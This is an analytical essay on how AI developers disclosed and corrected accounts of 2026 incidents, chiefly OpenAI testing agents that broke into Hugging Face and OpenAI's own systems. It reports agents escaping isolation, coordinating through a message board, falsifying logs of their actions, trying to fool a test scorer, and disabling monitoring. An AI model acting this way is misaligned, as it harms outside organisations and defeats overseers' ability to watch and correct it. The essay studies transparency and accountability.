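OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by using agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a task on their own. Some of these agents got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Audience | What OpenAI told them |
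|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Hugging Face | Nothing about its models; as a customer, it asked whether the attack had affected its data |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | Its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | Public | Its models had carried out the attack; findings were preliminary |
| 28 and 29 July | Public | Updates on the models, on four accounts at other services, and on outside reviewers |
| 5 August | Black Hat, a security conference | Agents had communicated through a message board and had also broken into OpenAI's own systems |
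| 26 August | Public | A technical report and a shorter post, both mentioning warning signs since May |
| 16 September | Public | Six more incidents |
| By 16 November | California's attorney general | More than 80 losses of control, according to the state |

OpenAI made a public statement one day after finding that its models were linked to the attack. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary, promised to share more, and volunteered that it had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test. It also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack. By these measures, OpenAI did much better than Cruise.

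The 21 July statement still left out that separate agents had been working together, which OpenAI's responders already knew. According to OpenAI's later technical report, in the first hours of 20 July they had disabled 311 software repositories that the agents were using as a message board. The statement described what "the models" had done, so readers would probably have imagined one or two programs, when about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI can't have known that number on 21 July, but it could have written that agents had communicated with one another and that it didn't yet know how many were involved.

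### How OpenAI found out

In its statement, OpenAI described the break-in at Hugging Face and then wrote, "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." Most readers would take this to mean that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the attack on Hugging Face.

According to the technical report, the alert came on 19 July, six days after that attack ended. The agents had triggered it by breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) writes that his favorite detail in the Black Hat talk was that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel passwords that Hugging Face had already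 canceled.

The July sentence is true if "this anomalous activity" means the agents' misbehavior in general. But it is a half-truth about how well OpenAI was monitoring, which matters to anyone wondering whether the company would notice the next attack.

California's complaint, by contrast, understates OpenAI's role in discovering its loss of control. The Attorney General's Office wrote that OpenAI claims to have become aware of the loss only "after it was informed of the cyberattack by Hugging Face". The order of events is correct, since Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before OpenAI's alert. But a reader would think that Hugging Face told OpenAI its agents had escaped its control, when OpenAI's own alert had started the investigation.

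### Reassurances that needed correcting

In the July statement, OpenAI said its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment". A group of state attorneys general disputed this in a letter of 4 August on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They wrote that the environment was not secure and isolated, and that OpenAI had failed to confirm that it was.

OpenAI had a fair answer to that letter, because the same statement explained how the models got out, so readers could tell the isolation had failed. But the phrase "highly isolated" became harder to defend on 26 August, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had seen agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, eight weeks before the statement. Whoever wrote the phrase may not have known this, but the company already had it on record.

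A week after the first statement, OpenAI added that no models planned for upcoming release "were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". This seems to be accurate. But OpenAI disclosed in its August technical report that agents using a relative of Astra, its next model, had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The relative was a separate model with different later training, and OpenAI didn't plan to release it. A customer waiting for Astra would still have wanted to know about this, but the earlier statement covered only the Hugging Face exploit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, counted the incident as one of two important new facts in the report. The other was that staff had seen the agents' message board several times, starting in May, without stopping the work.

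OpenAI handled another correction well. On 21 July it had called the model mainly responsible a "pre-release model", which sounds like a product about to ship. On 28 July it added a dated note at the top of the same page, explaining that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly does not treat such changes as a failure of reporting. It says the failure would have been "changing the claims silently".

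Later accounts are sometimes less blunt than early ones. In July OpenAI wrote that its models had used "stolen credentials". In August it mostly called the passwords the models started with "publicly exposed". Both descriptions fit, since people had left the passwords where anyone could find them and the models had no right to use them. The August wording is more precise about where the passwords came from, but it also sounds more innocent.

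### A technical report and its summary

On 26 August OpenAI published two accounts of the Hugging Face incident. The longer one is 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The shorter one, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is a blog post with a timeline of 16 events.

The two accounts differ over the events of 27 June. In the technical report, OpenAI says that a monitoring tool raised an alert that day. Responders traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Two weeks later, agents in further runs of the same test attacked Hugging Face.

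Neither the post's narrative nor its timeline includes this alert. OpenAI does mention in the post that a team noticed the agents' behavior in late May, and that the leaders who handled an outage on 5 July didn't realize what the message board meant. A reader would conclude from this that the warnings never reached the people who dealt with security incidents. The technical report shows that some of those people did connect the activity to the test and let it continue. The post falls short of the standard for a faithful summary here, though it linked to the full report.

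Reporters read the longer document. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) put the June alert near the top and quoted OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI showed some candor in publishing these facts, even though the summary left some things out.

In other ways the post reveals more than the technical report. It quotes the agents' reasoning at length, including one agent that wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" during the attack. The technical report includes almost none of this reasoning, as Mowshowitz complained. He also wanted to know how OpenAI's employees had reasoned at the time, which neither document explains.

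### The outside investigators

OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate independently. Three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had read METR's text in advance, and METR corrected and edited it in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI also drew on METR's investigation for its own report, but METR didn't see that report before publication and didn't try to confirm its claims.

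METR's account made the incident look larger and stranger. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers could already use. OpenAI had written in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR thought they broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. OpenAI's mistake seems honest, and the investigators made similar ones. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said their understanding "shifted greatly" in their last days at the company, when they received much fuller data.

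OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first sightings in May and the break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI's response to the incident was also out of scope. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR paraphrased the others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

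In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) objected that a company with so much at stake had decided who would investigate and what they would see, though they credited OpenAI for bringing in outsiders at all. METR found the company "very forthcoming" and noted that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back, the second time to give them more complete data. METR also admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

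The dates METR's review covered matter more than the redactions. The warnings of May fell outside that period. METR mentioned the events of late June and early July only briefly, and almost all the transcripts it read came from 7 July or later. OpenAI wrote that its technical report covered technical lessons and that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. So neither account explains why the people who saw the agents misbehaving let the work go on, or whom they told.

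The evidence was also less solid than in the Cruise case, because the agents under investigation had been able to write in the record that every account was supposed to be checked against. They had looked for ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small successful fakes. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much, but couldn't rule it out. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material.

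### What California says it was told

California opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, Duball reported on 2 October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The complaint contains facts OpenAI has published, descriptions of private correspondence, and accusations that no court has tested.

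| Subject | OpenAI's account | California's account | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | Its models carried it out | The same | Agreed |
| Earlier warnings | Some could have led to an earlier response | OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" | The warnings are agreed, the blame is not |
| Other incidents | Several published since July | More than 80 losses of control, admitted to the state | Rests on the state's description of a private reply |
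| Promises about safe testing | It takes misalignment seriously | They misled customers and the public | Allegation |
| Cooperation | Constructive | OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation | Disputed |

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "has lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". In a press statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI's reply to the state isn't public, so outsiders don't know whether "lost control" was OpenAI's phrase or the state's.

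They also don't know how serious the incidents were. Some may have been minor. In July OpenAI described agents that opened two accounts at outside services and only read what was there, and a list of every such case could quickly grow long. Others sound worse. California alleges that agents broke into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

OpenAI had said publicly on 28 July that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which models used other people's exposed passwords. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six more incidents in September, along with a new internal process for reporting them. Someone who read both announcements would have been unlikely to guess a total above 80. Neither announcement was necessarily false, because OpenAI was still searching and may have been counting different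 things. But once the company had a total to give the attorney general, it could have published that total and explained what it counted.

California complains that OpenAI gave it little more than the number of incidents. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen letters to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, the regulator learned the total without details of each incident, whereas the public had heard about some incidents and didn't know how many there were.

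Part of this may have an ordinary legal reason. OpenAI's technical report says that its lawyers hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help them. Under American law, that arrangement can protect the experts' notes and drafts from a subpoena, though not the underlying facts. The state and the public might therefore never read the most complete analysis of the attack.

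The statements the state calls misleading are OpenAI's earlier promises that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments too secure to escape. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that California is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

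If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. Misleading statements could cost much more. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, the courts counted individual misleading communications, and the penalty came to about $302 million. If a court counted OpenAI's promises about its testing this way, it could fine the company far more for those promises than for the testing itself.

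### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity". He pointed to the technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organizations, stronger safeguards in its research systems, and a new framework for finding and disclosing such behavior. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified.

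California's AI safety law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, but the company announced it within a day of making the connection. It then gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their own models hacked real systems during testing too. The state's case would also have been much weaker without OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may notice that OpenAI published an embarrassing finding and that the state used it in a lawsuit against the company six weeks later.

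That is a real drawback of suing over disclosures. But it can't protect earlier statements if they were misleading, and a court can hardly judge promises about monitoring without looking at what the monitoring did. The fact that other developers had the same trouble doesn't help OpenAI defend those promises either. If those developers also told customers that their models couldn't get out, they may have been wrong too.

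The dispute had changed little by early December. In his newsletter of 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on any of the claims.

### Which corrections arrived

OpenAI took 36 days from its first statement to publish the earlier warnings, while Cruise took 21 to publicly disclose the dragging. Comparing them on speed alone is unfair to OpenAI, which had to reconstruct the work of hundreds of agents, some of which had tampered with their logs. Cruise had one short video and knew the missing fact before it briefed any regulator. Five weeks was reasonable for most of what OpenAI learned about the agents.

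OpenAI took a long time to report the warnings of May and June, given that its own staff had seen them at the time and didn't have to reconstruct them from anything the agents wrote. The company could have written on 21 July, or a few days later, that it was checking whether anyone had noticed signs of trouble before the attack. That would have told readers what was still unknown without blaming anyone.

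OpenAI also corrected only part of its account. It has added three dated updates to its 21 July page, identifying the "pre-release model" as a prototype and linking to the August findings. But it has left the sentence about discovering the activity internally unchanged, with no note. The public seems to have learned the figure of more than 80 from the state's lawsuit.

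## Tying every version to one record

OpenAI updated its 21 July page three times without revising the sentence about how it discovered the attack. A company can easily miss such a sentence if it has no list of which public statements depend on which facts. Finance and climate science have had much longer to work out how to keep a short account consistent with a long one.

### Liability for the summary

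A company that offers shares to the public in the EU must usually include a summary of at most seven A4 pages in its prospectus. Under the EU's Prospectus Regulation of 2017, investors can sue over the summary alone only if it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent when read together with the rest of the prospectus, or if it leaves out key information they need to decide whether to invest. The company must include a notice of this liability in the summary.

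Suppose the same rule covered system cards, and a developer's two-page summary reported a refusal rate of 99% while page 90 of the full card reported 84% for users who persist. Someone harmed by relying on the summary could cite the mismatch, so the developer's lawyers would have a reason to check the summary against the full card before publication.

The words "when read together" also help the company, because it can argue that page 90 explains what the summary leaves out. That is a fair answer to a pension fund with its own analysts, but not to a parent who would only read two pages. The rule also covers only differences between two parts of one company's document, so other parts of prospectus law have to deal with a finding that is missing from both.

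### Links and reconciliations

Since 2009, American mutual funds have been able to send buyers a short "summary prospectus," usually three or four pages long. Its contents come from the opening section of the full prospectus, in the same order, and the online copy must link each section to the fuller treatment. Since July 2024, funds have also had to send similarly short shareholder reports, with the financial statements and other details online.

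Reusing the same text is an easy way to prevent contradictions. A developer could paste the system card's own summary of a test into the launch post, with a link to the section that describes the test. A link to the top of a 200-page file is much less useful. Readers learn from either link only if they follow it, but the link can protect the company even if they don't. American law, for example, allows a fund to treat the full prospectus as part of what it gave the buyer, as long as the fund has followed the rules for making it available.

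The SEC has a separate rule for companies that invent their own profit measures, such as "adjusted earnings" that exclude costs they consider unusual. Since 2003 its Regulation G has required them to give the closest standard measure as well, and to show how to get from one to the other. For example, a company might announce an adjusted profit of $50 million. Its reconciliation starts with a net loss of $20 million, then adds back $45 million of pay in shares and $25 million of restructuring costs. An investor who thinks pay in shares is a real cost can subtract it again and get a profit of $5 million.

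A developer could reconcile its refusal rates in the same way:

- All tests: 2,192 refusals in 2,250 (97.4%)
- Minus tests in which the user persisted: 210 refusals in 250 (84%)
- Equals tests in which the user asked once: 1,982 refusals in 2,000 (99.1%)

The second line shows what the 99% headline leaves out. But reconciliation works in finance because accountants have agreed on how to calculate net income, and there is no agreed standard for refusal rates. A developer could choose a flattering baseline and reconcile every other figure to it. Reconciliation also requires numbers, so it can't be applied to a launch post that describes the safeguards as "robust".

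### Approving every line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a far more laborious method. Its scientists write chapters that can fill thousands of pages, then a summary for policymakers that runs to a few dozen pages. Delegates from member governments approve this summary line by line in a session of about a week, while the scientists check that each sentence still fits the evidence. References in curly brackets show which parts of the long report support each statement. The governments also "accept" the chapters, but without debating them line by line.

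When the delegates change the summary's wording, a chapter may no longer match it, so the scientists edit the chapter for consistency. The edit is harmless if they only replace a term or round a number as the summary does. If they changed a finding, they would be rewriting the evidence to suit the summary.

Critics accused the IPCC of doing that when the climate scientist Ben Santer revised a chapter on human influence after a 1995 meeting in Madrid, partly to respond to comments from governments. In the Wall Street Journal, the physicist Frederick Seitz called this a corruption of peer review. The IPCC's leaders answered that its procedures allowed the changes and that the chapter's conclusions hadn't been suppressed. They had the better argument, but Seitz's accusation would have been harder to make if readers could have seen a list of the edits and the reasons for them. The IPCC has since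 published lists of such changes.

If an AI developer's launch post and test log disagree, the developer should normally correct the post. It should change the log only if the log is wrong, and even then it should keep the old entry.

### One set of results, two displays

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that collects published AI test results in one database and displays them in two ways. Most visitors see a summary mode meant for regulators and other non-specialists, and anyone can switch to a research mode. Both modes use the same records, so nobody has to write two versions.

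| What the record contains | Research mode | Summary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test settings | Lists each missing setting | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" |
| Scores that disagree | Gives the gap and the settings that differ | Describes the problem in a plain sentence |
| Scoring method | Gives the type of score, its range and any AI judge | "Higher scores rank higher" |

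Readers can also trace each score to its source. For example, they can trace GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics test, to a 500-question version of the test, its advanced section, and the organization that reported the result.

The researchers interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff between February and April 2026. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could repeat a test. All the policy staff wanted to know who had reported a score, and said people in their field needed clear takeaways because they had little time to work through technical details. One called the amount of time the tool saved "huge". The comments are encouraging, but they come from a dozen people at most, and the team has not yet systematically studied how well people use the tool.

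The summary mode can still mislead readers, because "Higher scores rank higher" is good news on a mathematics test but bad news on a test of weapons knowledge. Writers can also still choose which figure to headline, as the team's own findings show. Where more than one party had reported a model's results on the same test, scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 7.2% of cases. When the researchers counted only groups of results on the same measure from several organizations, the share was 51.9%. Both figures come from one database, but the paper's introduction gives only the larger one.

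Reuel and colleagues also found that, of about 50,000 combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In a smaller set of results that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers gave none. Some of the missing details may be in system cards that the tool didn't cover, but a reader comparing scores can't be expected to find them there.

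Most other reporting standards specify what evaluators should write down. STREAM, for example, covers tests of chemical and biological dangers. Developers following it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they ran it and how they interpreted the results. Every Eval Ever is a common file format for results from different testing tools, and it supplies much of the data in Evaluation Cards. Standards that require people to fill in another form have tended not to catch on, so Reuel's team extracts most of the information automatically. None of these standards can show a test the developer never published.

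### A claim table for the refusal tests

A developer can keep its own version of such a database by recording where each public sentence came from and who received it. The table could look like this for the three sentences about the invented refusal tests.

| | "The model refuses 99% of harmful requests." | "The model refused 97% of harmful requests in our tests." | "The model refuses 99% of harmful requests made once, but 84% when the user persists." |
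|---|---|---|---|
| **Source figure** | 1,982 of 2,000 | 1,982 of 2,000 plus 210 of 250 | 1,982 of 2,000; 210 of 250 |
| **Test conditions** | User asks once | User asks once; user persists | User asks once; user persists |
| **Model snapshot** | 4 March | 4 March | 4 March |
| **Test date** | 9 March | 9 and 11 March | 9 and 11 March |
| **Owner** | Head of marketing | Head of investor relations | Head of safeguards testing |
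| **Audiences** | Customers | Investors | Regulator; system card readers |

The 99% sentence fails because it doesn't mention that the user asked once, a condition recorded in the table. Adding the word "once" wouldn't be enough, because the other columns show that the company also has a result for persistent users. The head of marketing then has to explain why customers don't need that result.

The 97% sentence fails on its source figure because someone combined the results of two tests. A rule that flags any sentence with two sets of conditions but only one percentage would catch this. The owner would then have to justify combining the results or give both numbers.

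The last row shows the differences between audiences. In this example the regulator knows about the 84% and customers don't. Some of these differences may have a good reason, but someone at the company now has to write it down.

The table needs the snapshot and date for each figure because retraining can change the figures. If retraining in June raises the rate for persistent users to 93%, the developer's website can use the new figure, but a hospital that still runs the March snapshot should keep seeing 84%. If the table doesn't list the snapshot, whoever updates the website will probably update the hospital's page too.

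The source has to be a measurement, not another document. In one chapter of its 2007 assessment, the IPCC wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It cited a report from the conservation group WWF, which relied on a magazine interview. Every step had a reference, but none led to data. The IPCC expressed regret in 2010.

A larger weakness of the table is that it starts from sentences somebody chose to write. If the testers also found that a persistent user usually gets what he wants over ten separate conversations, and nobody mentions this in public, the table has no entry for it. So the developer also needs to list the important findings and mark which audiences have received each one. Every blank needs a reason, such as "would help attackers" or "doesn't affect this audience's decision", and an outside reviewer could learn more from those blanks than from the finished documents.

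Maintaining all this takes less time than it may seem. At 15 minutes per sentence, a launch post with 40 factual sentences would take ten hours.

### Version numbers and change logs

Safety frameworks change often, so a claim about a threshold means little without a version number. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on one page, with dated notes and, for most of the recent updates, a "redline" that marks the changed words. Anthropic issued four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026.

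In its note on the May update, Anthropic said it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" someone make such a weapon, and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its models might give relevant attackers significant help but that they did not meet the new threshold. The sentence "our models are below our threshold" may therefore be true under the May version but doubtful under the February one. The redline shows which words changed, but Anthropic didn't mention in its note that the new threshold is harder to reach.

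Small corrections can matter too. The change log on the second page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has one entry, dated six days after publication. Anthropic had written that the model had a limit of one million tokens, or pieces of text, in one test, when it had no limit. The entry gives the old wording, the new wording and the section. Anyone comparing the score with another model's would want to know about the change.

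A review also needs the version number of the text it covers, since approval of one version doesn't extend to later ones. In May, METR reviewed a report that it expected Anthropic to change, so it promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion.

### Sending the correction to everyone

Anthropic's accounts of its models' break-ins show why the list of audiences matters. On 30 July, the company described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and promised to update the post if any details changed. It also answered questions from Congress. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office repeated Anthropic's statement that the earliest incident had happened in April 2026 and gone unnoticed for about three months.

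On 9 September Anthropic told the public about the fourth incident, which dated from January. The earliest known incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, which strengthens the letter's criticism of Anthropic's monitoring. A congressman who had kept only the company's reply would have had the wrong number of incidents and the wrong date for the earliest one. Anthropic's table would have needed an entry for "earliest incident: April", with Congress listed next to it, so that somebody knew to write to Congress again.

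In October, Anthropic published a further account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covered less serious behavior, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies, and Anthropic told the White House and each agency as well as the public. It left the organizations' names and some details out of the public version to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Each audience got a different amount of detail, but all learned that the incidents had happened.

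### A risk rating corrected six months later

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains a less common kind of correction, about the classifiers the company uses to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. A marker intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the company's reviewers had no logs in which they might have noticed the problem.

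Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report while this gap was open, and rated the risk "very low". It hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August it changed the February rating to "low".

Anthropic raised its old rating as well as its current one, which told readers that the risk had been higher than they thought in February, when some of them were deciding whether to rely on the models. It also published how it had looked for harm. Claude Sonnet 5 searched everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people paid to attack the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the attack transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, which is reassuring if Sonnet 5 didn't miss much.

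Anthropic sensibly concluded from the episode that other gaps it didn't know about had become more likely. This conclusion is probably the most useful part of the correction, because it affects how much readers should trust every other rating in the report.

The correction was hard to find, though. Mowshowitz locates it in section 4.6.1 of the 186-page document. The February report needs a note about the correction on its first page, and anyone who received the old rating privately needs to be told. The correction also has to reach the people who write the next document. A table linking the August report to the prospectus would have flagged the warning that safeguards "may" fail.

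### What a computer can check

Software can do much of the routine comparison. It can extract every number from a launch post and look for the same number in the system card, or ask a language model whether two statements can both be true. It would have caught a small discrepancy in *Evaluation Cards*, where Reuel and colleagues report 10 interviews and 101,843 results in the abstract but 12 and 101,955 in the main text. The discrepancy doesn't affect their conclusions, but it shows how easily versions can come to disagree, even when the writers are experts on inconsistent reporting.

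Such a tool will raise many false alarms. Suppose a developer checks 500 pairs of statements, of which five really conflict. If the tool catches 90% of real conflicts and wrongly flags 3% of the other pairs, it will raise about 19 alarms, and only four or five will be real. The tool is still worth using, since a person can read 19 pairs in about an hour.

Half-truths are harder to catch because each sentence agrees with the record. To test for them, the developer could show one group the launch post and another the full results, then ask both how many of 100 persistent users would get a harmful answer. If the first group says 1 and the second says 16, the post has misled its readers, even though a contradiction checker would have passed it.

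*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that developers could adapt. The researchers gave 235 people either a short card about a proposed AI system or the full report on its likely effects, and asked them to write an email for or against the system. Developers, compliance experts and members of the public all finished faster and wrote better emails with the card. The study supports writing short versions for experts as well as the public. But people can write a good email from a card that misrepresents the full report, so a test of faithfulness would also need to compare what card readers and report readers believe about the risk.

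### Consistently wrong

A mistake in a single shared record can spread to every document based on it. Suppose the refusal-test software crashed in 60 of the 250 tests with persistent users and counted each crash as a refusal. The model actually refused in 150 of the 190 tests that worked, or 79%, but the system card, the website, the regulator's filing and the prospectus would all give 84%. The claim table would show no errors, and the agreement between the documents would make the figure look well established.

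Making versions agree can also destroy evidence. METR could see that Anthropic had overstated its staff survey partly because the system card and the sabotage report described the survey differently. If an editor had used the more favorable description in both documents before publication, METR would have had less reason to ask about the survey. So a developer should investigate a mismatch before removing it, and record what it found.

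Outside review only helps with this problem if the reviewer can check the evidence behind the record. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked solely from Anthropic's internal copy of the August report. A reviewer in that position can find a weak argument or an unjustified redaction, but would need the raw transcripts, or permission to run the test again, to find a crash that the software counted as a refusal.

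Independent tests are a better defense, but they are rare. In the Evaluation Cards database, 98.2% of the pairs of models and tests had results from only one party. When a number has only one source, documents that agree on it are no more reliable than that source.

### Consistently empty

Lawyers could also make every version agree by removing the specific details. "We have implemented safeguards designed to reduce misuse" is consistent with a refusal rate of 99%, 84% or 20%. That sentence would pass every check described so far except the search for omissions.

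Something similar happened to the IPCC in Berlin in 2014, when governments were approving a summary on how to limit climate change. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, later wrote that delegates would agree to the matching section of the summary only if it lost nearly three-quarters of its text, since any government could object to wording it found uncomfortable. The remaining text was consistent with the chapter but told policymakers very little about the subject they were about to negotiate. The chapter kept its content, so researchers could still read what the delegates had cut from the summary.

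A developer can guard against this by deciding what each version must contain before it knows the results. For a test of safeguards, that might be the attack counts, the testers' hours and the model snapshot. Lawyers could still withhold one of these, but they would have to note the omission and give a reason. The person who ran the test should be responsible for the claim and have the right to object to the final wording, much as the IPCC's scientists can object to a sentence that the evidence doesn't support.

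The lawyers will also object that the claim table itself could end up in court, where it would show a prosecutor exactly who knew about the 84% and which audiences never received it. Some companies may decide it is safer not to keep one, but they would also lose evidence that could help them. A developer can rely on SB 53's good-faith exception much more easily if it can show what evidence it had for a sentence when someone approved it.
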